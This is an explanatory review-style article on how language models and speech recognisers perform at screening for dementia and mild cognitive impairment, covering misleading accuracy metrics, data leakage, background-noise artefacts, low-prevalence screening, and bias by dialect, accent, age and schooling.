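In early trials, researchers asked chatbots for a diagnosis without showing them any examples. Balamurali and Chen (2024), in *Performance Assessment of ChatGPT vs Bard in Detecting Alzheimer's Dementia*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard automatic transcripts of speech from the 71 people in the ADReSSo test set, 35 with Alzheimer's disease and 36 without. A short prompt asked which group the speaker could belong to, and a longer one also asked for comments on vocabulary, grammar and narration. The chatbots often didn't choose a group, and the researchers recorded those answers as "Unsure".

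| Chatbot and prompt | People with Alzheimer's disease identified | Healthy people identified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, short | 60% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, long | 83% | 33% | 58% |
| GPT-4, short | 11% | 58% | 35% |
| GPT-4, long | 29% | 53% | 41% |
| Bard, short | 89% | 28% | 58% |
| Bard, long | 89% | 11% | 49% |

Calling all 71 people ill would have been right 49% of the time, the same as Bard with the long prompt.

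GPT-4 looks worst because these accuracy figures count every "Unsure" as a mistake, and it gave that answer for more than half the people with Alzheimer's disease. Balamurali and Chen point out that a clinic would investigate an unsure case further. If "Unsure" counts as flagging someone for follow-up, GPT-4 was correct about 65% of the time across the two prompts, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 and 57% for Bard.

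Accuracy is even less informative when the groups differ in size. *Aiding Large Language Models Using Clinical Scoresheets for Neurobehavioral Diagnostic Classification* (Lin, Rasool and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could detect depression and related conditions in 189 interviews, 56 of them with patients. The model was right 70.9% of the time, but flagging nobody would have been right 70.4% of the time. Its F1 score was only 0.08, which, combined with the accuracy, implies that it found two or three of the 56 patients.

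F1 can also mislead, because flagging everyone can produce a high score. The same researchers tested GPT-4 on 715 people with aphasia (a language disorder that usually follows brain damage) and 352 without. GPT-4 scored 0.66, whereas calling everyone aphasic would have scored 0.80. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.87 when it wrote a program that trained a simple classifier on the transcripts.

### Examples, explanations and fine-tuning

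In *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2026) used the same 71 ADReSSo recordings to compare ways of improving on a bare prompt. They tested nine language models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. Their main measure was F1, and labelling everyone as ill would give a score of 0.66.

Most models did best when the prompt included typical labelled transcripts, meaning those closest to the average for each group. Randomly chosen transcripts were hardly better than none. With well-chosen transcripts, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both reached 0.81.

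For three small models, the researchers also added explanations of why each example had its label. On the 50 people they used to choose settings, the explanations raised all three scores, by 0.04 to 0.16. On the test set, only LLaMA 3.1 8B improved, and LLaMA 3.2 3B fell from 0.73 to 0.66 even with the most helpful explanations.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on labelled transcripts, gave the highest score. LLaMA 3.2 3B reached 0.83, with an AUC of 0.91. GPT-4o scored 0.79 after fine-tuning, slightly less than with examples alone. MedAlpaca, a model trained on medical text, scored 0.06, probably because it had trouble writing the required label. It scored 0.81 with a small classifier attached to its internal representation of the transcript.

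Many of these differences amount to only a few people. The fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B made 13 mistakes and GPT-4o made 15. LLaMA's accuracy was 82% (58 out of 71), with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 89%. The article's intervals are much narrower, often 0.01 or 0.02 either side of the score. They measure how much the result changes when researchers retrain the model from a different random starting point, not how much it might change with different patients.

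No repeat of this comparison with the leading models of late 2026 appears to be available.

### Adding the recording

In Taherinezhad and colleagues' study, none of the three models that accepted both sound and text did better than the best text-only models, even though they could also use hesitations and tone of voice. Phi-4 Multimodal came closest, with an F1 of 0.80 after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini tended to classify healthy people as ill, and Qwen2.5-Omni tended to classify ill people as healthy.

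In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?*, Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026) separated the contributions of sound and text by training small classifiers on the internal representations of Qwen models from 2024 and 2025. On ADReSS, the AUC was 0.63 with sound alone, 0.85 with a transcript alone and 0.89 with both. The sound added some information, but most of the information was in the words.

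They also tested whether written reasoning helps. Gemini 3.5 Flash received each training transcript with the correct diagnosis and wrote an explanation, and Qwen2.5-Omni learned to produce similar explanations. Adding these explanations to a classifier's input raised its AUC on ADReSS from 0.89 to 0.94. On LEADS, a study of early-onset Alzheimer's disease, the explanations made the classifier worse at telling impaired people from healthy ones. A combination of two older models, BERT for text and Whisper for sound, also reached 0.94 on ADReSS without explanations.

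The explanations were a poor guide to whether the diagnosis was right. Diagnoses were correct less often when the explanation mentioned the coherence of the story than when it mentioned repeated words or self-corrections. Wang and colleagues warn against reading these as faithful clinical explanations. Because Gemini was given the diagnosis in advance, the training examples show how to justify an answer rather than how to reach one.

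### Results for mild cognitive impairment

In the ADReSSo test set, the patients averaged 19 on the MMSE and the healthy group 29. To test milder impairment, Taherinezhad and colleagues also used the Delaware corpus, with recordings of 99 people with mild cognitive impairment and 106 without. The participants described three pictures, retold the Cinderella story and explained how to carry out a task. The final prediction for each of the 41 people in the test set was a majority vote across the tasks. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.80 with two examples and 0.82 after fine-tuning, and LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 0.74 and 0.76. Labeling everyone impaired would give an F1 of about 0.65.

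Although the article calls this external validation, a test on data from outside the original study, the researchers fine-tuned the models again on other Delaware recordings. The result therefore shows that the training method works on a second dataset, but not that a finished system would work on new people in a new place.

*LLMCARE* (2025) reports weaker results on the same corpus. Its best system, which combined a text model with 110 measures of language, had an F1 of 0.73 and an AUC of 0.70. On ADReSSo, its best F1 was 0.86. Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* that fine-tuned language models scored only 0.65 to 0.68 in that comparison, little better than calling everyone impaired.

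Omidi and colleagues also describe a test of GPT-4 on 52 people with mild cognitive impairment or normal cognition. Sensitivity was 77%, specificity was 83%, and the AUC was 0.80, down from 0.91 on the transcripts used to develop the prompt. The percentages are consistent with GPT-4 identifying 17 of 22 people with impairment. With so few people, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 57% to 90%.

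### A diagnosis from silence

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary body language. A machine learning classifier can go wrong in the same way when it relies on a clue that happens to match the right answer. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case in the Pitt corpus.

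Researchers trained wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that works directly on sound, to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using one recording per person. The accuracy on the Pitt corpus was suspiciously high, so they cut out all the speech, joined the silences together and trained the network again. They also repeated both tests after removing steady background noise and evening out the volume.

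| What the network heard | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | ADReSS | ADReSSo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 80.7% | 77.7% |
| Silence only | 98.9% | 63.1% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

The silences contain no words, and joining them hid where each pause began and ended. The network must have relied largely on background sound, such as noise from the room or the equipment. In another experiment that supports this explanation, the network was trained only on the participants' speech and tested only on the interviewer's. It still identified the participant's diagnosis correctly 83.1% of the time. On Mandarin recordings from a Shanghai hospital, accuracy on the same test was 64.1%.

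Cleaning the recordings removed most of the clue to diagnosis from the silent parts. Accuracy on cleaned silence was about 63%, the same as calling everyone ill in a sample of 168 patients and 99 healthy people. ADReSS and ADReSSo also come from Pitt, but their organisers had already reduced the noise. On ADReSSo, accuracy on silence was 61.3%, compared with 51% for calling everyone ill, so a faint clue may remain.

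### Which flaws can reach a transcript

Background noise doesn't directly affect a language model that receives only text. But if one group's recordings are noisier, a speech recogniser may make more mistakes transcribing them, and a model could learn to associate those mistakes with illness. Other flaws affect both text-based and audio-based systems.

| Flaw | Systems that use sound | Models that read only transcripts |
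|---|---|---|
| Background noise differs between groups | Yes | Only through recogniser errors or pause marks |
| The interviewer gives the diagnosis away | Yes | Yes, if the interviewer's words stay in |
| Groups differ in age or schooling | Yes | Yes |
| The same speaker is in the training and test sets | Yes | Yes |
| The model saw the test data during its original training | Yes | Yes |
| The diagnosis partly depends on the test | Yes | Yes |

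Lin and colleagues left the interviewer's words in their depression transcripts. Those words alone can reveal a good deal about the diagnosis, as when the interviewer asks how someone's treatment went.

Differences between the groups can also show up in a transcript. Braun and colleagues found that text length and the speaker's age can help predict a diagnosis.

### The same speaker in training and testing

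Many people in the Pitt corpus described the picture at several yearly visits. If researchers divide the transcripts at random, the same person can end up in both the training set and the test set. A classifier may then match that person's favourite phrases and repeat the diagnosis it learned for them. If 80% of all transcripts go into training and one of a person's three transcripts is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is about 96%.

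To avoid testing a classifier on people it was trained on, researchers can put all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set, or use only one recording per person. In *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening*, Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang (2026) had 552 transcripts from 266 people in the Pitt corpus and used 80% for training, but they don't say whether they kept each person's transcripts together. Their classifier, which used features from a small language model, had an AUC of 0.858. If they split the data by transcript, the AUC for new patients would probably be lower.

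Mekulu and colleagues also chose the cut-off that gave 90% sensitivity on the test set and then reported a specificity of 65% on the same set. Because the cut-off fits chance features of those transcripts, its sensitivity may be below 90% on others. The patients were also on average six and a half years older than the comparison group and had nearly two years less schooling.

### Test data the model may already have seen

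If a language model's training text included the test transcripts and their labels, the model could recall the diagnosis instead of working it out. Balamurali and Chen acknowledged that their chatbots might have seen ADReSSo samples. The chatbots' poor results suggest that any such exposure didn't help much in 2023, but they are weak evidence about later models. Unpublished recordings would provide a cleaner test.

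Reusing a public test set causes a milder problem, even if no model has seen the data. When Liu and colleagues wrote their article, 543 papers had cited the Pitt corpus. Suppose 20 teams have methods with a true accuracy of 80%, and each team tests its method on a different group of 71 people. The best result would be about 89% by luck alone. The results would vary less if every team used the same 71 people, but the top-ranked method would still tend to look better than it is.

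### Diagnoses that already depend on the test

A reference standard should be independent of the method under test. *LLMCARE* reports that specialists diagnosed the ADReSSo participants after a full assessment that included verbal tasks and the MMSE. If a clinician diagnoses dementia partly because a patient named only six animals, a program that counts animals will agree with the diagnosis partly because the clinician used the same count. A system that predicts a diagnosis from a picture description has the same problem if the clinician considered that description.

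Brain scans and other biological tests provide a more independent standard. LEADS has biomarker results for its participants, which help separate Alzheimer's disease from other causes of impairment. In that comparison, Wang and colleagues' best classifier, based on Qwen3-Omni-30B, had an AUC of 0.94. Circular diagnoses are therefore unlikely to explain all the success of speech-based prediction.

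### New recordings, languages and tasks

Even a study without these flaws shows only how a system performs on people and recordings like those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues' explanation-based classifier had an AUC of 0.94 when trained and tested on ADReSS, but 0.82 when trained on LEADS and tested on ADReSS.

In their main test, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*) trained a classifier on three collections of recordings and tested it on a fourth, repeating this until each collection had served as the test. One collection was in English and three were in Mandarin, with 663 people in total. With features from XLM-R, an older multilingual text model, the AUC averaged 0.77. It was 0.97 on one Mandarin collection but 0.52, close to chance, on another that mixed picture descriptions, fluency tests and conversation.

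They also examined 70 features of speech, such as the share of silence and the share of pronouns. For 59 of them, the difference between impaired and healthy people changed direction from one collection to another. For example, impaired people were silent less of the time than healthy people in one collection, but more of the time in the other three.

That count includes even tiny changes of direction. A feature unrelated to impairment would point the same way in all four collections only one time in eight, so 70 such features would produce about 61 conflicts. Many of the 59 may therefore be weak signs of impairment rather than signs that reverse between collections. Pronouns were more consistent, as impaired people used proportionally more of them in every collection.

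Adding a few selected features to XLM-R raised the lowest AUC from 0.52 to 0.615. The 95% confidence interval for this gain runs from −0.004 to 0.195, so there may be no real improvement.

A system can also fail for reasons other than language or equipment. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists six things that can change: the equipment, the population, the site, the diagnostic question, the time period and the clinic's routine. It reviews 83 studies of methods meant to handle such changes, 14 of them on speech and text. Most tested only a change of equipment or, less often, of site.

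### What 85% means when few people are ill

In most of these datasets, about half the people are ill. In a screening clinic the share is usually much smaller, so more of the flags are wrong. The share of flags that are correct is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of people tested who have the condition. Suppose a system has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, in line with the 85% accuracy that Xu and colleagues reported on ADReSS. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 people.

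| Prevalence | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 425 | 75 | 75 | 85% |
| 10% | 85 | 135 | 15 | 39% |
| 5% | 42.5 | 142.5 | 7.5 | 23% |

At 10% prevalence, the system flags 220 people, and 135 of them don't have the condition. At 5%, more than three in four flags are wrong. A negative result is more informative, since at 10% prevalence about 98% of the people the system clears are unaffected, compared with 90% of everyone tested.

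Raising specificity increases the share of correct flags the most. At 10% prevalence, a test with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity is correct in 39% of the cases it flags. Raising sensitivity to 95% increases that share only to 41%, while raising specificity to 95% instead increases it to 65%.

The example also assumes that sensitivity stays at 85% in the clinic, but it would probably be lower for people with milder problems than the ADReSS patients had.

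### Tests in primary care and prediction of later decline

The best evidence would come from a prospective study, which recruits people before anyone knows who has the condition. Researchers would register their analysis plan in advance so they couldn't choose a favourable cut-off afterwards. In an October 2026 review, Omidi and colleagues report that no screening method based on a language model has yet been tested this way in a clinical screening population.

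In *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment*, Colonel, Becker and colleagues (2025) recorded older patients' routine appointments and recruited a second group in another city to check the findings. This setting is close to the one in which a clinic would use a screening tool. However, their system analyses the sound of the conversation, so the study can't show how well a language model would do with a transcript.

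The largest study of later decline, *Discriminating Cognitive Stability from Incident Impairment with Verbal Fluency Scores* (Bushnell, Unverzagt and colleagues, 2025), used word lists from automatically transcribed fluency tests in a long-running American study of stroke. The researchers used a small language model to turn each list into numbers, calculated an impairment score from them, and tested whether that score predicted who would later fail a six-question memory and orientation test and keep failing it.

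The new score was associated with later impairment for both animal and letter fluency, even after Bushnell and colleagues adjusted for the number of words, age and other personal characteristics. The animal analysis included 2,076 observations from people who later became impaired and 36,299 from people who didn't. In a sample that large, even a small effect can be statistically significant. The researchers leave to future work the question of how many more people the new score would identify correctly. They also used a brief test, rather than a diagnosis, to determine who had become impaired.

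### Comparison with existing brief tests

A clinic that already uses the MMSE or the MoCA needs to know whether a speech system does better than that test on the same people. Mekulu and colleagues say their system does better than both tests, with an AUC of 0.858 against about 0.79 for the MMSE and 0.85 for the MoCA, but they don't describe giving all three tests to the same people.

The study's own data suggest the opposite. The patients averaged 19.9 on the MMSE with a standard deviation of 4.2, and the healthy group averaged 29.1 with a standard deviation of 1.1. If the scores were normally distributed, the MMSE would have an AUC of about 0.98 in this sample. That figure overstates the MMSE's accuracy, because the MMSE was part of the assessment behind the diagnosis. A fair comparison would need a diagnosis made without either test.

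*Associations between remote speech‐based and paper‐and‐pencil cognitive assessments* compares an automated telephone test of animal naming and word-list recall with conventional paper tests. In Spain, 91 people who were worried about their memory took both. The scores correlated moderately, which supports the telephone test's construct validity but doesn't show which method better identifies people who need help.

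Vasallo, Linz and colleagues (2026), in *A pilot study to assess the effect of integrating an automated speech‐based ...*, added a similar test to a public website about brain health. Users receive a report estimating their risk, and the pilot examines whether this encourages those at risk to see a primary care doctor. To show that the test benefits patients, researchers would also have to find out what the doctors concluded and what happened to people whose estimated risk was low.

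## Dialect, language and schooling

An automated score can be right on average and still be wrong more often for one group of speakers than for another. A fair test has measurement invariance, which means that people with equal ability have the same expected score whatever group they belong to. In symbols,

E(score | ability, group) = E(score | ability)

where E is the expected (average) score. Groups can still have different averages under this condition. If one group really contains more people with memory problems, its average should be lower. The condition fails when two people have the same ability but different expected scores because of their group.

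Suppose two people each name 15 valid animals in a minute. The clinic flags scores below 14, which is one standard deviation (4) below the normative mean of 18. An examiner counting by hand would flag neither person, but the speech recogniser drops one of the first speaker's words and three of the second's.

| | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Valid animals named | 15 | 15 |
| Animals in the transcript | 14 | 12 |
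| z-score | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Result | Not flagged | Flagged |

If scores are normally distributed, about 16% of healthy people fall below this cut-off. If the recogniser drops one word per person in a group, 23% of the healthy people in that group fall below it, and if it drops three, 40% do.

A clinic could cancel the average loss for each dialect by collecting separate norms with the same recogniser. That would take a large sample of healthy speakers of every dialect, and it wouldn't help someone whose speech the recogniser handles worse than is usual for their dialect.

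### Four reasons why one group may score lower

| Reason | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Real difference | More people in one group have dementia | The groups also differ on an independent assessment |
| Biased test | The letter-F test depends on spelling, so "phone" doesn't count, and people with little schooling have had less practice | People who do equally well on the independent assessment get different scores, even when an examiner scores by hand |
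| Biased transcript | The recogniser drops more words in one dialect | The score changes when someone corrects the transcript |
| Biased scorer | The model gives a worse grade to "she washing dishes" than to "she's washing dishes" | The score changes when only the dialect of the transcript changes |

Several of these can apply at once, and each needs its own remedy. A better speech recogniser, for example, does not fix a test that depends on spelling.

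### Recognition errors by dialect and accent

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers on matched recordings of Black and white Americans. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the average word error rate as 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary can't explain it.

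Scott and colleagues' own test is more like a word list. People from Washington State read single words inside a fixed sentence ("write ... today"), and the researchers ran the recordings through the 2022 versions of four commercial systems. Each ethnic group had only four speakers, so one person with an unusual voice could change a group's figure considerably.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open speech recognisers. In one set of recordings, Americans from seven ethnic groups read the same prompted sentences, and Black speakers had the highest error rate with every recogniser. A second set allowed a comparison of accents.

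| Speech | Recogniser | Comparison group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched recordings (Koenecke and colleagues) | Five commercial systems, 2020 | White, 19% | Black, 35% |
| Single words (Scott and colleagues) | Four commercial systems, 2022 | White, 15% | Black, 20% |
| Prompted sentences (Ginjala and colleagues) | Whisper large-v3 | White, 9.4% | Black, 10.2% |
| Prompted sentences (Ginjala and colleagues) | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | White, 2.8% | Black, 8.5% |
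| Read sentences (Ginjala and colleagues) | Whisper large-v3 | Best-recognised accent, 3.6% | Indian accent, 19.0% |
| Read sentences (Ginjala and colleagues) | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Best-recognised accent, 4.4% | Indian accent, 7.8% |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made fewer errors on Black speakers' recordings than the other eight recognisers, but still three times as many as on white speakers' recordings. For a test with a fixed cut-off, the number of lost words matters more than this ratio. If each error removed one word, a list of 15 animals would lose an average of 1.3 words for Black speakers and 0.4 for white speakers. At the 2020 error rates, the losses would be 5.3 and 2.9. The gap would therefore have shrunk from about 2.4 words to 0.9, although the recordings differ and recognisers usually make fewer errors on read sentences than on lists of unconnected words.

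A newer or larger recogniser isn't always more accurate for every speaker. On Indian-accented speech, Whisper medium had an error rate of 13.2% and large-v3 had one of 19.0%, partly because large-v3 inserted more words that nobody had said. A clinic that switched to large-v3 could lower its overall error rate but get worse transcripts of speakers with Indian accents.

Recording conditions can also widen the gap in error rates between accents. With moderate background noise, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian ones. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silence a quarter as long as the recording, Whisper small's error rate for African accents more than quadrupled, while the rate for Canadian accents hardly changed. People taking a fluency test often fall silent while they search for another word, so recordings of these tests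 could have a similar problem.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, examined whether the gap in error rates between accents changed across 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight datasets, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It shrank significantly over time in only two datasets, and in one of those it grew again with the latest releases.

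Choosing the worst accent makes the gap look larger than it is for most speakers. The 16 systems also weren't the best available at each date. The largest setback, 65 percentage points, came with Meta's MMS, which its developers built to cover more languages rather than to improve English. The study therefore shows that a clinic can't assume a new release is safe for every accent, but not that the best recognisers have stopped improving.

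### Why a small pronunciation difference can cost a whole point

African American English is a variety of English with its own rules of pronunciation and grammar. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examines two of these rules in 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Speakers may simplify the consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes", and they may leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy".

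Mojarad and Tang found that leaving out the verb raised speech recognisers' error rate for the whole utterance. Simplifying final consonants mostly affected the word itself and had little effect on the overall error rate. When both features occurred together, their effects added up rather than multiplying. Larger or better-trained versions of the same systems made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. The study tested five older or smaller systems, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to the best current ones.

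In a fluency test, dropping a final consonant may do more harm than leaving out a verb, even though it has little effect on the recogniser's overall error rate. If someone says "wasp" without the final "p" and the recogniser writes "was", the person loses a point. A missing verb hardly matters, because a list of animals contains few sentences.

Other transcription errors affect scores only in some tests. Someone who pronounces "pin" and "pen" alike can lose a point when asked for words beginning with P, as can a French speaker who says both "porc" and "port". An overall word error rate doesn't show which errors change a score, so researchers should also report how many valid answers each group loses.

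### Older voices and impaired speech

Most people who take dementia tests are old, and recognisers tend to do worse with older voices. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) found that current systems still perform worse on older adults' speech in English and Chinese. In *WildElder* (2025), a study of older Chinese speakers, errors were fairly stable between the ages of 70 and 85 and then rose markedly. The recogniser also got a larger share of characters wrong for men (16.9%) than for women (10.4%).

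Cognitive impairment can also add transcription errors. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, had the small and medium versions of Whisper transcribe 83 older Americans reading commands to a voice assistant. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, the word error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for healthy people. The rate for people with mild cognitive impairment did not differ significantly from the rate for healthy people. The gap was narrower with the medium version.

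For *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026) recorded 208 German speakers taking clinical tests at nine memory clinics. On the animal test, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 13.9% for healthy people, 21.6% for those with mild cognitive impairment and 18.9% for those with dementia. On story recall, the rates were 10.8%, 17.7% and 25.2%.

Speech recognition errors can make a screening test look better than it is. If the recogniser drops more words from patients, their scores fall further below those of healthy people, and the test separates the groups more easily. But the recogniser may also drop words from a healthy person with a weak or hoarse voice, causing the test to flag them wrongly.

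Despite the errors, animal-naming scores from Whisper's transcripts correlated at 0.99 with scores from human transcripts. The scoring program counted only words that matched a list of animals and allowed for small misspellings, which kept many transcription errors from affecting the count. This is encouraging, but the automatic scores could still all be too low, and a single correlation across all speakers can't show whether Whisper missed more words from one group than another.

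### The same answer in two dialects

A perfect transcript can still lead to an unfair score if the model judges the dialect instead of the answer. Compare two invented descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture:

- "She's washing dishes and the water's running over."
- "She washing dishes and the water running over."

Both mention the same content units, so a rule-based score should be identical. A grammar score is less reliable, because leaving out small grammatical words can be a symptom of a language disorder but is also a normal feature of African American English. Without information about the speaker's usual dialect, a model can't determine from one sentence which explanation is correct.

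The closest clinical evidence on dialect comes from speech-language pathologists who complained that Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated "outta" and "hafta" as signs of impairment. Xu and colleagues report that this inflated four of the seven grades, including those for specific words and clear pronouns, which have nothing to do with casual pronunciation. The complaints concern informal speech in general, and the study did not compare dialects.

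Research outside medicine gives more direct reasons for concern. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), researchers converted exam questions into African American English, and models' accuracy fell by an average of 15.5% on social science questions and 18.2% on humanities questions. Some of the drop could come from awkward conversions, and models have improved since.

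*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on real social media posts paired with standard English versions. All six favoured standard English, even when the user was writing in African American English, and grammatical features triggered the preference most strongly. If a language model tidies up a transcript before it is scored, as GPT-4o did for Rajher and Žabkar, it could replace the speaker's normal grammar with standard grammar or treat the difference as an error.

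Telling the model to respect the dialect may not be enough. In the same study, prompting reduced the bias less than adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs, which a clinic can do only if it has access to those internals. Scoring patients one at a time may also be less biased than ranking them against each other, because *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found, according to its title, that models show more bias when they compare two dialects directly.

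No published study appears to have given a language model the same clinical answers in two dialects and compared the scores. The experiment would be fairly cheap. Native speakers would rewrite a few hundred transcripts in another dialect, and others would check that only the dialect had changed. The model would then score each version several times, so that researchers could separate the effect of dialect from ordinary variation between runs.

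### Schooling and adjusted norms

People with more schooling tend to name more words in verbal fluency tests, whether or not they are ill. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, describe age and education as among the most reliable predictors of verbal fluency. Many norms therefore account for both.

Adjusting for schooling can change a result in either direction. Suppose healthy people name an average of 15 animals if they had six years of schooling, 20 if they had eighteen, and 18 across everyone, with a standard deviation of 4 in each case.

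| Person | z-score, general norms | z-score, norms for the same schooling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years of schooling, 13 animals | −1.25, flagged | −0.5, not flagged |
| 18 years of schooling, 15 animals | −0.75, not flagged | −1.25, flagged |

The MoCA adjusts for schooling much more crudely, by adding one point for people with 12 or fewer years of it. Someone who left school after four years gets the same extra point as someone who stayed for 12, while someone with 13 years gets none.

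Even the number of years depends on how they are counted. Braun and colleagues add three years for vocational training, so a German who completed an apprenticeship would get the MoCA point after nine years of school (12 in total) but not after ten (13 in total). Their conversion table also gives nine years to people with no school certificate, so someone who left school at ten can be recorded the same way as someone who stayed until fifteen.

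The main argument for adjusting norms is that general norms flag too many healthy people with little schooling. The main objection is that adjusted norms can hide illness. Suppose 20% of a norm group have undetected dementia and name 10 animals on average, while the healthy members name 16. The group's mean is then 14.8, so its cut-off is at least a word too low. This is more likely in groups with poor access to health care, where more people with dementia are undiagnosed.

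When norms are divided by race, race can stand in for differences in school quality, income and health care, but it doesn't itself determine how many animals someone can name. A lower norm for one racial group treats the results of those differences as normal, so members of that group have to decline further before a clinic flags them. Yet a single norm for everyone could flag more of the group's healthy members. Clinics could instead measure the causes more directly, for example by asking about the quality of someone's schooling and the language they grew up with, or compare people with their own earlier scores.

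If an automated system produces an ordinary score, a lookup program can then apply adjusted norms to it. The norms can't be applied to a direct diagnostic prediction, because it doesn't include a score. One proposed solution is to put the person's age and education in the prompt, but then the size of the adjustment depends on the model, and a clinician can't check it against a table.

### The schooling gap in the Pitt corpus

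In Xu and colleagues' selection from the Pitt corpus, patients averaged 12.25 years of schooling and controls 13.91, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. If years of schooling were normally distributed, a classifier that detected only how much schooling a person had could distinguish patients from controls with an AUC of about 0.66.

Xu and colleagues allowed for schooling when they compared grades, but ADReSS matched its two groups by age and gender, which doesn't ensure that they had similar schooling. A simple check would be to compare how often the system wrongly flags healthy people with less schooling and healthy people with more.

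Most of the available samples include too few people with little schooling for this check. Xu and colleagues' Wisconsin patients averaged more than 15 years of schooling. In Cohn and colleagues' study, 81 of the 83 participants had attended college and 74 were white. Neither sample can show how well a system would work for a 75-year-old who left school at age 12.

### Results in other languages

Language models can follow scoring rules in languages other than English, as Kang and colleagues' Cantonese system shows, but diagnostic prediction transfers less easily. Rui, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CogBench* with one English and two Mandarin sets of recordings. They fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 model that accepts sound and text, on English or Mandarin. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each diagnosis, multiplied by 100. The last row shows the score for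 always giving the most common diagnosis.

| Training | English (ADReSSo) | Mandarin (NCMMSC2021) | Mandarin (CIR-E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 55.9 | 19.1 | 26.2 |
| Fine-tuned on English | 74.7 | 21.3 | 28.5 |
| Fine-tuned on Mandarin (NCMMSC2021) | 61.9 | 71.4 | 51.0 |
| Always the same answer | 34 | 18 | 22 |

Training on English improved the model's results on English, but on Mandarin it still did only slightly better than giving the same answer every time. The weak Mandarin result could be due to the language, the different set of possible answers, or both. The English task had only two answers, Alzheimer's disease or not, so the model saw no training examples of mild cognitive impairment, which the Mandarin tasks included as a third answer.

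Rui and colleagues also tested four smaller networks that used only sound, this time merging the Mandarin diagnoses into the same two categories. The networks trained on NCMMSC2021 scored 71 to 87 on other recordings from that set. On English they scored 32 to 40, about what they would score by always giving the same answer. But they scored only 45 to 53 on CIR-E, which is also in Mandarin, so much of the loss must come from differences in the people, the recordings or the tasks. CIR-E is small, with 153 recordings from 54 people.

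In the study, a language model classified a healthy English speaker with a perfect MMSE score as impaired, partly because the description ended in an unfinished sentence. This kind of error is a particular risk for people tested in a second language. They often pause or restart while looking for a word, so a model that treats hesitation as a symptom could flag them as impaired too often.

The German recordings suggest that the choice of task can matter a great deal, even within one language. Braun and colleagues asked Mistral 3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters, to sort people into healthy, mildly impaired and demented groups without any training examples. With only a picture description, it correctly identified an average of 45.6% of each group, where guessing would give 33%. When it also received the person's later description of the picture from memory, the average rose to 66.0%.

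A corpus in a new language doesn't automatically represent its dialects. Braun and colleagues' transcribers changed regional forms into standard German, so that "hamma" became "haben wir" ("we have"). This makes words easier to search for, but it also affects error rates, because a recogniser that writes "hamma" as spoken is marked wrong. If a language model is tested only on the human transcripts, the test doesn't measure how it would score a patient who speaks a dialect, because the regional forms have been removed.

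### Norms written by a language model

Collecting norms is slow and expensive, especially for small groups. In *Towards Synthesizing Normative Data for Cognitive Assessments*, Yan, Chotkowski and colleagues (2025) propose having a language model generate them. They asked GPT-4o to describe the Cookie Theft picture as each person in the Pitt corpus might, given the person's age, gender, MMSE score and diagnosis, but not their schooling. They conclude that the method is feasible and could add data for under-represented groups.

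Their own results suggest otherwise. The median length was similar, at 92 words for the real healthy speakers and 102 for GPT-4o's imitations, but the imitations varied much less. The middle half of them fell between 93 and 113 words, a range only a third as wide as the real speakers' 72 to 132.

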